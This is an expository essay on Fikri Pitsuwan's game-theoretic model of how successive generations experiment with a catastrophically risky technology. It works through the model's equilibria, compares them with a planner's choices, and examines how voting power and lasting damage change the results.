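# Fikri Pitsuwan's model of how generations experiment with catastrophically risky technology

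## The paper and its model

Some technologies benefit the people who use them but carry a chance of catastrophe for everyone, and the only way to find out how dangerous they are is to use them. The economist Fikri Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, treats this as a game in which the decision passes from each generation to the next. He asks when short-lived, self-interested generations will use such a technology, and whether they will use it more or less than would a hypothetical planner who maximises the discounted sum of all generations' payoffs.

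Pitsuwan finds that the game has a range of equilibria. An equilibrium here is a rule, the same for every generation, that no generation gains by breaking if the others follow it. In some equilibria people use the technology in circumstances where the planner would not (over-experimentation), and in others they leave it alone where the planner would use it (under-experimentation). If people are moderately patient, one equilibrium matches the planner's choice exactly, even though nobody in the game is trying to serve the distant future.

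The paper began as a chapter of Pitsuwan's doctoral dissertation at Cornell University, where he received his PhD in 2021. He did part of the work that year at the Early Career Conference Programme of the Global Priorities Institute, guided by the economists Antony Millner and Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan. The institute existed at Oxford from 2018 to 2025 and studied questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, according to its *History of GPI*. In the programme's 2022 round, according to the institute, early-career economists and philosophers came to Oxford for four weeks to work on a supervised project and present it at a closing conference. Pitsuwan had moved to ETH Zurich by the time he finished the manuscript, dated 31 May 2022. The institute published it that July as Working Paper 6-2022. He now teaches at Cornell's Brooks School of Public Policy.

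The paper seems to have no journal version. ETH Zurich's list of Fikri Pitsuwan's publications includes it only as a working paper, and his profile on IDEAS, an economics database, shows a single journal article, on capping corporate profits.

### Slot machines and batteries

Economists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler doesn't know the machine's odds, and each pull wins or loses money and reveals a little about the odds. In a *strategic* bandit, as Hörner and Skrzypacz explain in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (2016), several players face copies of the same machine and learn from one another's pulls.

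Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, identified two forces in such games. One is free-riding, where each player would rather let the others experiment because everyone learns from the results. The other is encouragement, where a player may experiment today to bring forward the others' experiments. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied a simpler case in which the news comes as a rare, unmistakable success, and found that free-riding leads to too little experimentation in every equilibrium of the type they consider.

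Pitsuwan builds mainly on the reverse case, which Keller and Rady (2015) analyse in *Breakdowns*, where the rare event is a costly failure. In their example, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires in several incidents on Boeing's 787. In the simplest version, a good machine never fails, so a single failure proves the machine bad, and every stretch without one makes the players more confident, hence the phrase "no news is good news". The players therefore grow bolder and carry on until a failure occurs, whereas players waiting for a success become more pessimistic as time passes and eventually give up.

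Pitsuwan puts this game into discrete periods and makes two larger changes. Everyone alive bears the damage from a failure, whereas each of Keller and Rady's players bears only the damage from their own machine. Overlapping generations, each with a single turn, also replace Keller and Rady's fixed group of players who go on experimenting side by side. Together, these changes turn encouraging others to experiment from a benefit into a risk. Keller and Rady's players gain from drawing others in because they learn from the others' tests without bearing any damage. In Pitsuwan's game, a generation that uses the technology safely draws in successors who may then harm it.

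### The set-up

One generation is born in each period and lives for two, so a young generation and an old one are always alive together. Each generation chooses once, when young, between a risky technology and a safe one. The safe technology, which can be a tried alternative or simply not using the risky one, is worth zero. The risky technology gives the young who use it a sure benefit, s, but it may also cause a catastrophe, in which the young and the old each lose 1. The catastrophe is over by the next period, though in a variant of the model the damage lasts.

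The zero and the 1 are only a choice of units. A game in which a catastrophe does X times as much damage is equivalent to this one with s divided by X, so s is best understood as the benefit of one use divided by the harm a catastrophe does to each generation alive.

The technology is in either a good or a bad state, which never changes and which nobody knows. In the good state it never causes a catastrophe, while in the bad state each use causes one with probability λ, which Pitsuwan calls the fragility of the technology. He assumes that the expected damage of a use in the bad state, also λ, is greater than the benefit, s. A catastrophe proves that the state is bad, so no later generation uses the technology.

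Pitsuwan also assumes that λ is constant over time, which he acknowledges is for convenience. Societies may get better at handling a dangerous technology, or errors may accumulate and hostile users may multiply.

Pitsuwan uses symbols throughout rather than specific numbers. If s = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, for example, the benefit is a tenth of the damage, and in the bad state two in five uses end in catastrophe.

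### How beliefs move

All generations share a belief, p, which is the probability that the state is bad. A low p is optimistic and a high p pessimistic. Suppose that p starts at 0.20, and picture this as 100 possible worlds, of which 20 are bad and 80 good. The first generation uses the technology. A catastrophe follows in 8 of the 20 bad worlds (40% of them) and in none of the good ones. Anyone who has seen no catastrophe must therefore be in one of the 92 remaining worlds, of which 12 are bad, and 12/92 is 0.130. This is Bayes' rule, and in symbols the new belief after a use without a catastrophe is

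p′ = p(1 − λ) / (1 − pλ).

Repeating the step gives the following.

| Uses without a catastrophe | Bad worlds left | Good worlds left | Belief p | Chance that the next use causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.200 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 12 | 80 | 0.130 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 80 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 80 | 0.051 | 0.020 |

This growing confidence is rational. Before the first use, there is an 8% chance that the belief will jump to 1 and a 92% chance that it will fall to 0.130, and the average weighted by those chances is still 0.20. But about one bad world in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216) gets through three uses unharmed, and by then its inhabitants are 95% sure, wrongly, that they live in a good one.

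If a generation chooses the safe technology, p doesn't change. Pitsuwan contrasts this with a climate model by Gerlagh and Liski, in which every period without a catastrophe improves the outlook regardless of what anyone does. In his own model, generations learn only by using the risky technology, so he calls its use experimentation. The word is slightly misleading, because the young who use the technology never choose again, and the result matters to them only through what it leads the next generation to do. Pitsuwan calls the effect of one generation's use on later generations' beliefs, and therefore on their choices, the informational externality.

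### What a generation stands to gain and lose

A generation's payoff over its two periods of life is

(s − pλ)a − δ(1 − pλa)p′λa′.

Here a is 1 if the generation uses the risky technology when young and 0 if it doesn't, and a′ and p′ are the next generation's choice and belief.

The first part covers youth. A user gets s for certain and suffers damage of 1 with probability pλ, where p is the believed chance that the state is bad and λ is the chance that a use goes wrong if it is. With s = 0.1, λ = 0.4 and p = 0.20, the expected gain is 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02.

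The second part covers old age, when the generation can get hurt but has nothing to gain. The product p′λa′ is the chance that the next young cause a catastrophe. It is multiplied by 1 − pλa, the chance that no catastrophe has happened already, because after one the next young would abstain and old age would be safe. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next period relative to this one, and a higher δ means more patience.

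The formula leaves out the harm to those who are already old when the young decide, which is the payoff externality. At a belief of 0.20, a use does expected damage of 0.08 to the old and the same to the young. The two generations together therefore face expected damage of 0.16 for a benefit of 0.1, but the young count only the damage to themselves and so see a gain.

With δ at 0.9 and the belief at 0.20, the formula gives four possible payoffs. The arithmetic is not in Pitsuwan's paper but follows directly from it.

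| This generation | The next generation, if there has been no catastrophe | Payoff to this generation |
|---|---|---|
| abstains | abstains | 0 |
| uses | abstains | 0.020 |
| abstains | uses | −0.072 |
| uses | uses | −0.023 |

If the next young will use the technology whatever the present young do, the present generation does better to use it too, because using gives −0.023 and abstaining gives −0.072. If the next young will use it only after the present young have used it safely, the present generation does better to abstain, because abstaining gives 0 and using still gives −0.023. The belief, the benefit and the danger are the same in both cases. Only people's expectations of a generation not yet born differ, and this is how the game can have many equilibria.

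Pitsuwan looks for equilibria in which each generation's choice depends only on the current belief, p. The rules that matter are threshold rules, under which a generation uses the technology if p is at or below a certain level and doesn't otherwise. A higher threshold means more experimentation, because generations use the technology even when they are fairly pessimistic.

Throughout the mathematics in Pitsuwan's paper, δ is a discount factor, so a high δ means patience. Some of the proofs call it a "discount rate", but the introduction uses that term in its usual sense, the speed at which people discount the future, so that a high rate means impatience. Each period in the model is half a lifetime, so δ is not an annual figure. If a period lasts thirty years, discounting at 3% a year makes δ about 0.41, and a δ of 0.9 corresponds to only about 0.35% a year.

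### Reckless young, cautious old

The model's oddest assumption is that the young take the risks and the old want them to stop. Pitsuwan knows that this reverses the usual story. In economic models of public debt or carbon emissions, the old enjoy the benefits and die before the consequences arrive, while the young try to restrain them. He argues that dangerous new technology is different because profit-seeking firms drive research in fields such as artificial intelligence and biotechnology, and the gains go to people who still have careers and fortunes to make. The old, "beyond career ambition and corporate profits", care only about avoiding a catastrophe.

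The "young" in the model need not be very young. Pitsuwan points out that a generation could live for some time before its turn comes without behaving any differently, so the two groups can represent the people now in charge and those who have handed over to them.

That makes the assumption easier to accept, but the obvious doubt remains: people who have handed over often still profit. They own shares, directly or through their pensions, and the elderly stand to gain more than most from a new medicine. It would not take much of this to upset the model. At a belief of 0.130, the next generation's use costs the old 0.052 in expectation. If the old received a little over half of the benefit that the young get, they would want the young to go ahead, and the fear of encouraging one's successors would turn into a hope. (This too follows from the payoff formula; Pitsuwan does not consider the case.)

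Pitsuwan also offers a reading without old age, in which each generation lives for one period and the second part of the payoff represents a parent's concern for a child. This concern is strange because the parent minds if the child suffers a catastrophe but gives no weight to what the child gains from the technology. At a belief of 0.130, a child who uses the technology expects to gain 0.1 and lose 0.052, so a parent who counted both would be glad for the child to use it.

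## What the young choose alone, and what a planner would choose

If the young had no old age to worry about, they would use the risky technology whenever the benefit, s, was at least as large as the expected damage, pλ. They would therefore use it at any belief p up to s/λ, which is 0.25 when s = 0.1 and λ = 0.4. Pitsuwan calls this the myopic threshold. Old age moves the threshold up or down, depending on what the young expect the next generation to do.

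### Preemption and caution

Suppose that the next young will use the technology unless a catastrophe happens first. Let δ be 0.8 and p be 0.30, and picture 100 possible worlds again, 30 of them bad. If the present young abstain, the next young cause a catastrophe in 12 worlds (40% of 30). If the present young go ahead, they cause a catastrophe in 12 worlds, and nobody in those worlds uses the technology again. The next young then cause a catastrophe in 7.2 of the other bad worlds (40% of 18).

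Going ahead therefore costs the present young 0.02 while they are young, because they gain 0.1 and expect damage of 0.12. But it lowers the risk they face in old age from 0.12 to 0.072, and at a δ of 0.8 that is worth 0.038 to them. They use the technology at a belief at which they would otherwise have left it alone. Pitsuwan calls this preemption. In general, a generation that expects the next to go ahead anyway uses the technology at beliefs up to

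s / [λ(1 − δλ)],

which is 0.368 here.

Pitsuwan explains preemption by saying that if the next generation is "going to sabotage the world", the present one would rather do it first and get the benefits. His formula suggests a different reason. The young get the same benefit from their own use, and run the same risk in their youth, whatever the next generation does, so the prospect of sabotage alone would not move the threshold from 0.25. The threshold moves because a catastrophe now stops the next generation from using the technology, which means the young are bringing forward a disaster that might otherwise strike when they are old.

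Now suppose that the next young will use the technology only if the present young have used it safely. At a belief of 0.20, going ahead gains the present young 0.02 in youth, but a safe use would lead the next young to go ahead too, and they would cause a catastrophe in 4.8 of the original 100 worlds. At a δ of 0.8 this costs the present young 0.038, more than they gained, so they abstain. The threshold for a generation in this position is

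s / [λ(1 + δ(1 − λ))],

or 0.169. This is caution: the young hold back from a use that would pay in their own youth, because success would embolden their successors.

If the next generation will abstain whatever the present young do, the present young face no risk from the technology in old age, and their threshold is again s/λ. Pitsuwan also works out the best response to a next generation that would use the technology only if the present one didn't. No threshold rule can produce that pattern, because using the technology safely never makes anyone more pessimistic about it.

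### A range of equilibria

Pitsuwan's Theorem 1 is that every threshold within a certain interval is an equilibrium. The upper end of the interval is the preemptive value. The lower end is the larger of the cautious value and

s(1 − λ) / [λ(1 − s)],

which is 0.167 in the example. With δ at 0.8, the equilibrium thresholds run from 0.169 to 0.368. He calls the equilibria above s/λ preemptive and the rest cautious.

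The 0.167 in the extra condition at the lower end is the belief to which 0.25 falls after one safe use. If every generation were supposed to follow a threshold of 0.15 and the belief were just under 0.25, a safe use would lower it to just under 0.167. That is still above 0.15, so the next young would abstain whatever happened. The present young would then have nothing to fear in old age and a small gain to make now, so they would break the rule. The threshold therefore can't be below 0.167, because at beliefs just under 0.25 the young abstain only if they fear that a safe use would encourage their successors.

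Under any threshold rule, the starting belief determines whether the technology is ever used. If the belief is at or below the threshold, use continues until a catastrophe, which is practically certain if the technology is dangerous. If it is above the threshold, nobody ever uses the technology or learns whether it was dangerous. Pitsuwan connects this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that we live during "the hinge of history", because if a society can only rarely change its starting belief, a great deal depends on those occasions.

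Theorem 1 also claims that no other kind of rule can be an equilibrium if all generations follow the same one and look only at the current belief. This second claim appears to be wrong. With δ at 0.8, take the rule "use the technology if p is at most 0.20, or if it is between 0.28 and 0.29". At 0.285, a generation that abstains leaves the belief unchanged, so the next generation uses the technology, and the abstainers expect to lose 0.091. If they use it themselves, they expect to lose 0.069. At 0.25, abstaining is safe, and using the technology has an expected loss of 0.048. The same check at every other belief shows that no generation gains by breaking the rule, so it is an equilibrium even though it isn't a threshold rule. In his proof, Pitsuwan finds the best choice against each possible response by the next generation and gets a threshold each time, but he overlooks that the response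 can change as the belief changes. The rules he identifies are still equilibria, and his comparison with the planner relies on those.

The interval is wider when the young are more patient, because both preemption and caution come from what may happen in old age, which matters more to them when δ is high. As δ falls towards zero, the interval shrinks to the single threshold of 0.25. Pitsuwan likens this to the folk theorem, a family of results showing that patient players who repeat a game forever can sustain many outcomes. These include cooperation that would collapse in a single round, because each player fears later retaliation. The comparison is loose, since each generation in his model moves only once and none retaliates. A generation that uses the technology when the rule is to abstain suffers for it only because its success makes the next generation bolder.

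A known end date removes all the equilibria except s/λ. The last young generation has no successors to fear, so it uses the technology at beliefs up to 0.25. At those beliefs, the generation before it expects its successors to go ahead regardless, so it does the same. Above 0.25, using the technology would make it worse off even in its own youth, and abstaining keeps its successors from starting, so its threshold is also 0.25. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, but it requires a last generation to start from.

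The argument depends on λ staying constant. In an appendix, Pitsuwan studies a game of two generations in which the fragility can differ between them, and preemption and caution both return. Suppose δ is 1, as in the appendix, and the first generation's λ is 0.4. If p is 0.30 and the second generation's λ is 0.3, the second will use the technology whatever the first does, and the first uses it too, although alone it would have abstained. If p is 0.20 and the second generation's λ is 0.6, the first uses the technology at half scale (the appendix allows partial use), which is the most it can use without tempting the second to use it.

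### The planner's threshold

The planner counts the damage to the old as well as to the young, so one use at belief p is worth s − 2pλ in the period when it happens. A planner who cared only about that period would stop at a belief of s/(2λ), or 0.125, which is half the myopic threshold of the young.

But the planner also cares about every later generation. Since each safe use strengthens the case for the next, the real choice is between never using the technology and using it until a catastrophe. In a good world, using it yields s in every period for ever, and the discounted total is s/(1 − δ). In a bad world, each use is worth s − 2λ on average and there is a 1 − λ chance of getting through to the next period, which makes the total (s − 2λ)/(1 − δ(1 − λ)). The planner goes ahead if the gain in the good world, weighted by 1 − p, is at least as large as the loss in the bad world, weighted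 by p. The two are equal when p is

(s/λ)(δλ + 1 − δ) / (δs + 2(1 − δ)),

and this is the threshold in Pitsuwan's Theorem 2. He derives it by a longer route.

When δ is 0.8, the good world is worth 0.5 and the bad world −1.35, and the planner's threshold belief is 0.271. When δ is 0.95, the two worlds are worth 2 and −1.63, and the threshold is 0.551. When δ is 0.99, the good world's value rises to 10 while the bad world's falls only to −1.72, and the threshold is 0.853.

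The loss hardly grows because a catastrophe happens only once. In a bad world, people use the technology two and a half times on average and gain a total of 0.25. Then a catastrophe strikes, each of the two living generations loses 1, and people give up the technology for good because they now know it is dangerous. The net loss can't exceed 1.75 however much weight later generations get, whereas the gain in a good world has no limit. So the planner's threshold approaches 1 as δ does, and a planner who gave every generation equal weight would want people to try the technology unless it was certain to be dangerous.

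The planner's choice leaves the earliest generations with an expected loss. With δ at 0.95 and p at 0.50, the planner goes ahead even though the people alive in the first period expect a combined loss of 0.3. Judged from the start, the fifth period is the first with a positive expected result.

### Where the two agree

Putting the numbers into Pitsuwan's formulas gives the following comparison.

| Discount factor δ | Equilibrium thresholds | Planner's threshold | Outcome |
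|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.192 to 0.313 | 0.167 | all over-experiment |
| 0.8 | 0.169 to 0.368 | 0.271 | one equilibrium is optimal |
| 0.95 | 0.167 to 0.403 | 0.551 | all under-experiment |

A gap between the thresholds does harm only if the starting belief falls inside it. At a δ of 0.5 and a belief of 0.18, people use the technology in every equilibrium in the table, and the expected total for society is −0.016, slightly worse than if nobody had invented it. At a δ of 0.95 and a belief of 0.45, nobody ever uses the technology, although it has a 55% chance of being harmless and the planner would expect a total gain of 0.37 from trying it.

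Pitsuwan shows in Theorem 3 that one of the equilibria matches the planner's choice if people's patience, δ, lies within an intermediate range. When people are impatient, neither the young nor the planner gives much weight to the future, but the young also ignore the harm to the old, so they use the technology too much. When people are very patient, the planner puts great value on finding out whether the technology is safe, but most of the benefit goes to people born after the present young are dead. The young ignore that benefit, so they use the technology too little. In the intermediate range, the overuse from ignoring the old and the underuse from ignoring future generations can cancel out.

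Pitsuwan also considers a version without the payoff externality, in which a catastrophe hurts only the generation that causes it. Nobody then has a reason to fear the next generation, so preemption and caution both disappear and the only equilibrium threshold is s/λ. The planner's threshold is higher at every δ above zero. At δ = 0.8, for example, it is 0.464, against 0.25 for the young. The young still experiment too little because they won't take a loss to inform people they will never meet.

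With s = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, the range in Theorem 3 runs from a δ of 0.593 to one of 0.897. If a period is thirty years, for example, this means discounting the future at between about 1.7% and 0.4% a year. Recommended rates fall on both sides of 0.4%. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) advised the UK Treasury to keep its rate of pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later, at 0.5% a year. They regarded zero as the other plausible value. A rate of 0.5% makes δ about 0.86, which is inside the range, while zero makes it 1, where every equilibrium threshold is too low. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) found the same split when they surveyed over 200 specialists for *Discounting disentangled*. The most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%.

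The appropriate discount rate also depends on what the payoffs measure. Freeman and Groom recommend 2% a year for discounting risk-free benefits in money over the first thirty years, partly because they expect people to grow richer. That makes δ about 0.55, just low enough for every equilibrium threshold to be too high. The model has no economic growth, so pure time preference seems the better comparison, but the choice of rate determines whether people in the model use the technology too much or too little.

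The range also depends on the stakes. If the damage from a catastrophe to each generation were 100 times the benefit of one use, instead of 10 times, the range would run from 0.559 to 0.839. A rate of 0.5% a year would then fall outside it, on the side of under-experimentation.

Another restriction is that the model uses the same δ for the weight the young give to their own old age and the weight the planner gives to later generations, though the two need not be equal. Suppose the planner's δ is 0.95 and the young can have any δ. As the δ of the young approaches its upper limit, the highest equilibrium threshold approaches only 0.417, well below the planner's 0.551. A planner who discounts later generations very lightly will therefore find every one of these equilibria too cautious, however much people care about their own old age.

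### Which equilibrium people would play

An optimal equilibrium exists, but people may not play it. Pitsuwan regards all the equilibria as "equally focal", meaning that none stands out as the one people would settle on, and he leaves open how a society might reach a good one. He adds that s/λ is arguably the most likely, since it is an equilibrium at every discount factor. It is also the one that remains an equilibrium when the end date is known, and it is the least demanding to play, because people need only weigh their own benefit against their own immediate risk.

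If he is right about that, Theorem 3 is less reassuring than it first appears. The planner's threshold equals s/λ at only one discount factor, 1/(1 + λ − s). In the example this is 0.769, which is a discount rate of about 0.9% a year with periods of thirty years. If people are less patient than that, they use the technology at beliefs where the planner would not, and if they are more patient, they leave it alone at beliefs where the planner would try it. At 0.5% a year, the planner would use the technology at beliefs up to 0.332, but a society that started at a belief of 0.30 and followed s/λ would never try it or learn what it had given up.

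## Giving the old a vote, and damage that lasts

When the young decide alone, they ignore the harm that a catastrophe would do to the old. The obvious remedy is to give the old a vote, which Pitsuwan models for catastrophes that end within one period. The vote helps only if the young still outweigh the old, and it can't help a very patient society. In a separate extension he makes the damage last, but he never combines the two changes. If the damage is permanent, the result can reverse, and the old may need most of the power for the vote to help.

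### An equal vote

In the voting version, each period's decision maximises a weighted sum of the payoffs of the two living generations. The young have a weight of π, their share of political power, and the old have 1 − π. The old have nothing to gain and no later period to worry about, so a use of the technology is worth −pλ to them. Adding the two payoffs with their weights and dividing by π gives

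(s − pλ/π)a − δ(1 − pλa)p′λa′.

This differs from the payoff of the young alone only in dividing the immediate damage, pλ, by π. If the young have all the power, π is 1 and the two payoffs are the same. If the two generations have equal power, π is 1/2 and the damage counts twice, once for each generation.

The weighted sum comes from a model of elections that Song, Storesletten and Zilibotti (2012) applied to government debt in *Rotten Parents and Disciplined Children*. A group's weight depends on its size, its turnout and how much the issue matters to it compared with others. As in other models of public debt, the young resist borrowing, but their reason resembles the caution in Pitsuwan's game. They expect a future government to respond to the debt by cutting the public goods they will want in old age.

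Multiplying the voters' payoff by π turns it back into the original one, with πs in place of s and πδ in place of δ. The equilibria therefore follow from Theorem 1 without further work, and the highest threshold is πs/[λ(1 − πδλ)]. With s = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, an equal vote gives these results:

| Discount factor δ | Equilibria, young alone | Equilibria, equal vote | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
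| 0.2 | 0.223 to 0.272 | 0.118 to 0.130 | 0.136 |
| 0.5 | 0.192 to 0.313 | 0.109 to 0.139 | 0.167 |
| 0.8 | 0.169 to 0.368 | 0.101 to 0.149 | 0.271 |

Pitsuwan proves in Proposition 1 that every equilibrium under the equal vote is below the planner's threshold, for any benefit, fragility and discount factor.

With δ = 0.8 and a belief of 0.20, using the technology brings the two living generations a benefit of 0.1 and expected damage of 0.16. Together they expect to lose 0.06, so they vote against it. The planner, who also counts later generations, expects a total gain of 0.13 from the same use. The voters count all the immediate harm but none of the gain to later generations. When the young decide alone, they also ignore the harm to the old, which at least partly offsets ignoring the later gain. Giving the old an equal vote removes this offset.

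Giving the old an equal vote can make the outcome better or worse, depending on the discount factor δ. Pitsuwan's conclusion that equal power makes the outcome even worse, and that some tension between young and old seems crucial, is therefore too sweeping. At a δ of 0.8, the equal vote rules out an optimal equilibrium that the young alone could have reached. But it brings society within 0.02 of the planner's threshold when δ is 0.2, whereas the young alone overshoot it by at least 0.087. A δ of 0.2 implies a very impatient society (a discount rate of over 5% a year if a period lasts thirty years), but harm to the old is the main problem in such a society.

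### How much power the young should have

If the young have half the power or less, every equilibrium has too little experimentation, and if they have none, nobody ever uses the technology. The useful shares are therefore above one half. To find one, Pitsuwan starts from the threshold that voters would follow if they ignored their successors, πs/λ, which is always among the equilibria. Setting it equal to the planner's threshold gives

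π = (δλ + 1 − δ) / (δs + 2(1 − δ)).

At a δ of 0.5, this is two thirds. The equilibrium thresholds then run from 0.139 to 0.192, and the planner's is 0.167.

In the example, the formula gives the young a share of the vote that rises with patience, δ. The share is about one half when δ is near zero, because a planner who cares only about the present agrees with an equal vote. It reaches 1 when δ is 0.769. For δ between 0.769 and 0.897, the young can keep all the power because one of their preemptive equilibria is already optimal. So for every δ up to 0.897, some share gives an optimal equilibrium, which is Theorem 4.

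When δ is above 0.897, no voting share for the young makes the voters stop where the planner would. At a δ of 0.95, the young alone stop at a belief of 0.403 or lower, while the planner would continue up to 0.551. Giving the old a vote can only lower the voters' threshold, and the people who would vote for more experimentation are not yet born. The formula gives the young a share of 2.2 here, which would leave the old with a weight of −1.2 and count harm to them as a benefit of the technology.

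In the abstract, Pitsuwan puts the political result more strongly, writing that power biased towards the young supports an optimal equilibrium "most often". This is true if society can adjust the share to suit its patience, but a fixed share supports one much less often. By his formulas, a permanent two-thirds share for the young allows an optimal equilibrium when δ is between 0.34 and 0.66. The young alone have one between 0.59 and 0.90, so the vote moves the range without making it much wider. At a δ of 0.86, which corresponds to Freeman and Groom's 0.5% a year, a two-thirds share would produce too little experimentation in every equilibrium. For an optimal equilibrium to exist at that δ, the old could have at most about 9% of the power. There is also no reason to expect an election to produce the right share, since turnout and the size of each generation are unrelated to how dangerous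 a technology is.

### Damage that lasts

Substituting new values for s and δ also accounts for two other changes to the model, risk aversion and lasting damage. Risk aversion acts like a smaller s and a larger δ, so it discourages use and widens the range of equilibria but doesn't change the form of the results. Lasting damage affects the young similarly but changes the planner's problem much more.

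Suppose that a catastrophe costs each living generation 1 in every period for τ periods, where τ is at least 2. The young who cause one now suffer from it in old age as well, so it costs them 1 + δ instead of 1. A third or fourth period of damage makes no difference to them because they are dead by then. The equilibria are therefore the same for every τ from 2 upwards, including permanent damage. They run from the larger of

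s / [λ(1 + 2δ − δλ)] and s(1 − λ) / [λ(1 + δ − s)]

up to

s / [λ(1 + δ(1 − λ))].

At a δ of 0.8, the range is 0.110 to 0.169. The upper end is the cautious value from the original game, so people in these equilibria are never bolder than those in the most cautious equilibrium with temporary damage.

Pitsuwan reports that preemption disappears. Bringing a disaster forward no longer spares the young in old age, because the damage lasts. He is right by his definition, since no equilibrium is above s/λ, or 0.25. But a generation that ignores its successors would no longer stop at s/λ. It would count the damage it suffers in both periods of its life and stop at s/[λ(1 + δ)], which is 0.139, and some of the equilibria are above that.

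A belief of 0.15 shows why. Of 100 possible worlds, 15 are bad, and using the technology once causes a catastrophe in 6 of those. Using it therefore gives the present young 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04 in youth. If the next young will abstain whatever happens, the damage in those 6 worlds takes another 0.048 (0.06 × 0.8) from the present young in old age, so they do better to abstain. If the next young will instead go ahead unless a catastrophe stops them, 6 worlds are damaged in the present young's old age even if the present young abstain. If the present young go ahead, 9.6 worlds are damaged, 6 by them and 3.6 by the next generation. The extra 3.6 worlds reduce their payoff by only 0.029, so they go ahead. A weaker form of preemption remains because some of the damage they risk causing would have happened without them.

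### How long is too long?

The planner counts the damage to everyone alive in each of the τ periods, including people born after the catastrophe. The threshold becomes

(s/λ)(δλ + 1 − δ) / (δs + 2(1 − δ^τ)),

where δ^τ is δ multiplied by itself τ times. If the damage is permanent, δ^τ is replaced by zero. With the usual numbers, the formulas give the following.

| How long the damage lasts | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
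|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.271 | 0.551 | 0.853 |
| 2 periods | 0.163 | 0.371 | 0.731 |
| 3 periods | 0.123 | 0.283 | 0.641 |
| 4 periods | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.571 |
| 10 periods | 0.070 | 0.120 | 0.350 |
| For ever | 0.0625 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| *Equilibria, if 2 periods or more* | *0.110 to 0.169* | *0.099 to 0.159* | *0.097 to 0.157* |

At a δ of 0.8, one of the equilibria is still optimal if the damage lasts for two or three periods. If it lasts for four (120 years, with thirty-year periods), the young use the technology too much in every equilibrium. More patient societies switch from using it too little to using it too much only when the damage lasts longer. At a δ of 0.95, they still use it too little when the damage lasts for four periods, and can use it optimally when it lasts for ten.

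Pitsuwan notes that the planner becomes more cautious, but he doesn't compare the planner's threshold with the equilibria. His formulas imply a result for permanent damage that is not in the paper: every equilibrium has too much experimentation, whatever the benefit, the fragility or the discount factor. To see this, write x for 1 − λ. The planner's threshold is then (s/λ)(1 − δx)/(2 + δs), and no equilibrium threshold is below (s/λ)/(1 + δ + δx). The planner's is lower if

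(1 − δx)(1 + δ + δx) < 2 + δs.

The left side multiplies out to 1 + δ − δ²x(1 + x). This is less than 2, because δ is less than 1, so the inequality always holds.

The gap can leave society with an expected loss. With δ at 0.8, a good world is still worth 0.5 in total, but a bad world is now worth −7.5 instead of −1.35. At a belief of 0.08 that the world is bad, people use the technology in every equilibrium, and the expected total for society is −0.14. Later generations now have to live with the consequences of an early test, which the young also ignore.

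### Patience and permanent damage

The table also contains a reversal that Pitsuwan doesn't mention. A very patient planner will try almost anything when the damage is temporary, but greater patience always makes the planner more cautious when the damage is permanent. With permanent damage, the planner's threshold falls towards s/(s + 2) as δ approaches 1. This limit is 0.048 in the example, and it is below one third for any technology in the model because s is less than 1.

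If the technology is harmless, people gain s in every period forever. If it is dangerous, a catastrophe eventually happens, and the two living generations together lose 2 in every period after that. A planner who gives the distant future nearly full weight can ignore the few periods before the catastrophe, so in the limit the choice depends on whether (1 − p)s is at least 2p.

If the damage eventually ends, however long it lasts, the threshold still approaches 1 as δ approaches 1, as in the original game. When δ is 0.8, the duration matters little, because the threshold is 0.070 for damage lasting ten periods and 0.0625 for permanent damage. When δ is 0.99, the thresholds are 0.350 and 0.048. So the conclusion that a planner who weighs all generations equally would try any technology not certain to be dangerous depends on the world eventually recovering. It might not recover from some of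 the catastrophes that motivate the paper, such as one caused by AI.

### The vote again

Since the young alone always go too far when the damage is permanent, the old must have some say if any equilibrium is to be optimal. How much they need follows from combining the two extensions, which Pitsuwan does not do. A catastrophe now costs the young 1 + δ and the old 1, so with weights of π and 1 − π the voters count it as 1 + πδ. The highest equilibrium threshold is

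πs / [λ(1 + πδ(1 − λ))],

and in the example the lowest is

πs / [λ(1 + πδ(2 − λ))].

When δ is 0.8, the planner's threshold of 0.0625 lies between these two thresholds only if the share of the young is between about 0.28 and 0.37. The old therefore need roughly two thirds of the power, the reverse of the paper's bias towards the young. An equal vote always gives too little experimentation when the damage is temporary, but here it gives too much, because its lowest equilibrium threshold is 0.076, above the planner's.

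The old in this model oppose every use of the technology, though they care no more about unborn generations than the young do. Their opposition helps when the damage is permanent, because it roughly matches the interests of people who would have to live with that damage. When the damage is temporary, future generations who would benefit from the test are helped in a similar way by the willingness of the young to take risks.

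The old don't always need a majority when the damage is permanent. If λ is 0.9 instead of 0.4, any share for the young between about 0.46 and 0.72 allows an optimal equilibrium. Using such a fragile technology in the bad state nearly always causes a catastrophe at once, so the young bear much of the risk themselves and need less restraint. Permanent damage makes the political problem easier in at least one respect, because some share for the young always allows an optimal equilibrium, however patient people are.

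### Delayed damage and learning by waiting

In all these versions, a catastrophe strikes in the same period as the use that caused it, so a generation that sees none knows that its own use did no harm. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, drop that assumption for irreversible catastrophes. Their planner controls a stock, such as the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and triggers a catastrophe by letting the stock exceed an unknown limit, but the catastrophe strikes only after a random delay. Past actions may therefore already have triggered one, and Liski and Salanié call the probability that they have "the legacy of the past". With such delays, a period without a catastrophe would be weaker evidence of safety for Pitsuwan's generations, and their confidence would have to grow more slowly.

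A large legacy can lead the planner either to experiment more or to cut back. If cutting the stock would do little to limit the damage, the planner experiments more, to enjoy the gains while they last. This resembles preemption, but here the disaster seems likely because of what people have already done rather than what their successors will do. If cutting the stock would limit the damage a good deal, the planner cuts it at first, grows more confident as time passes without a catastrophe, and may later start experimenting again.

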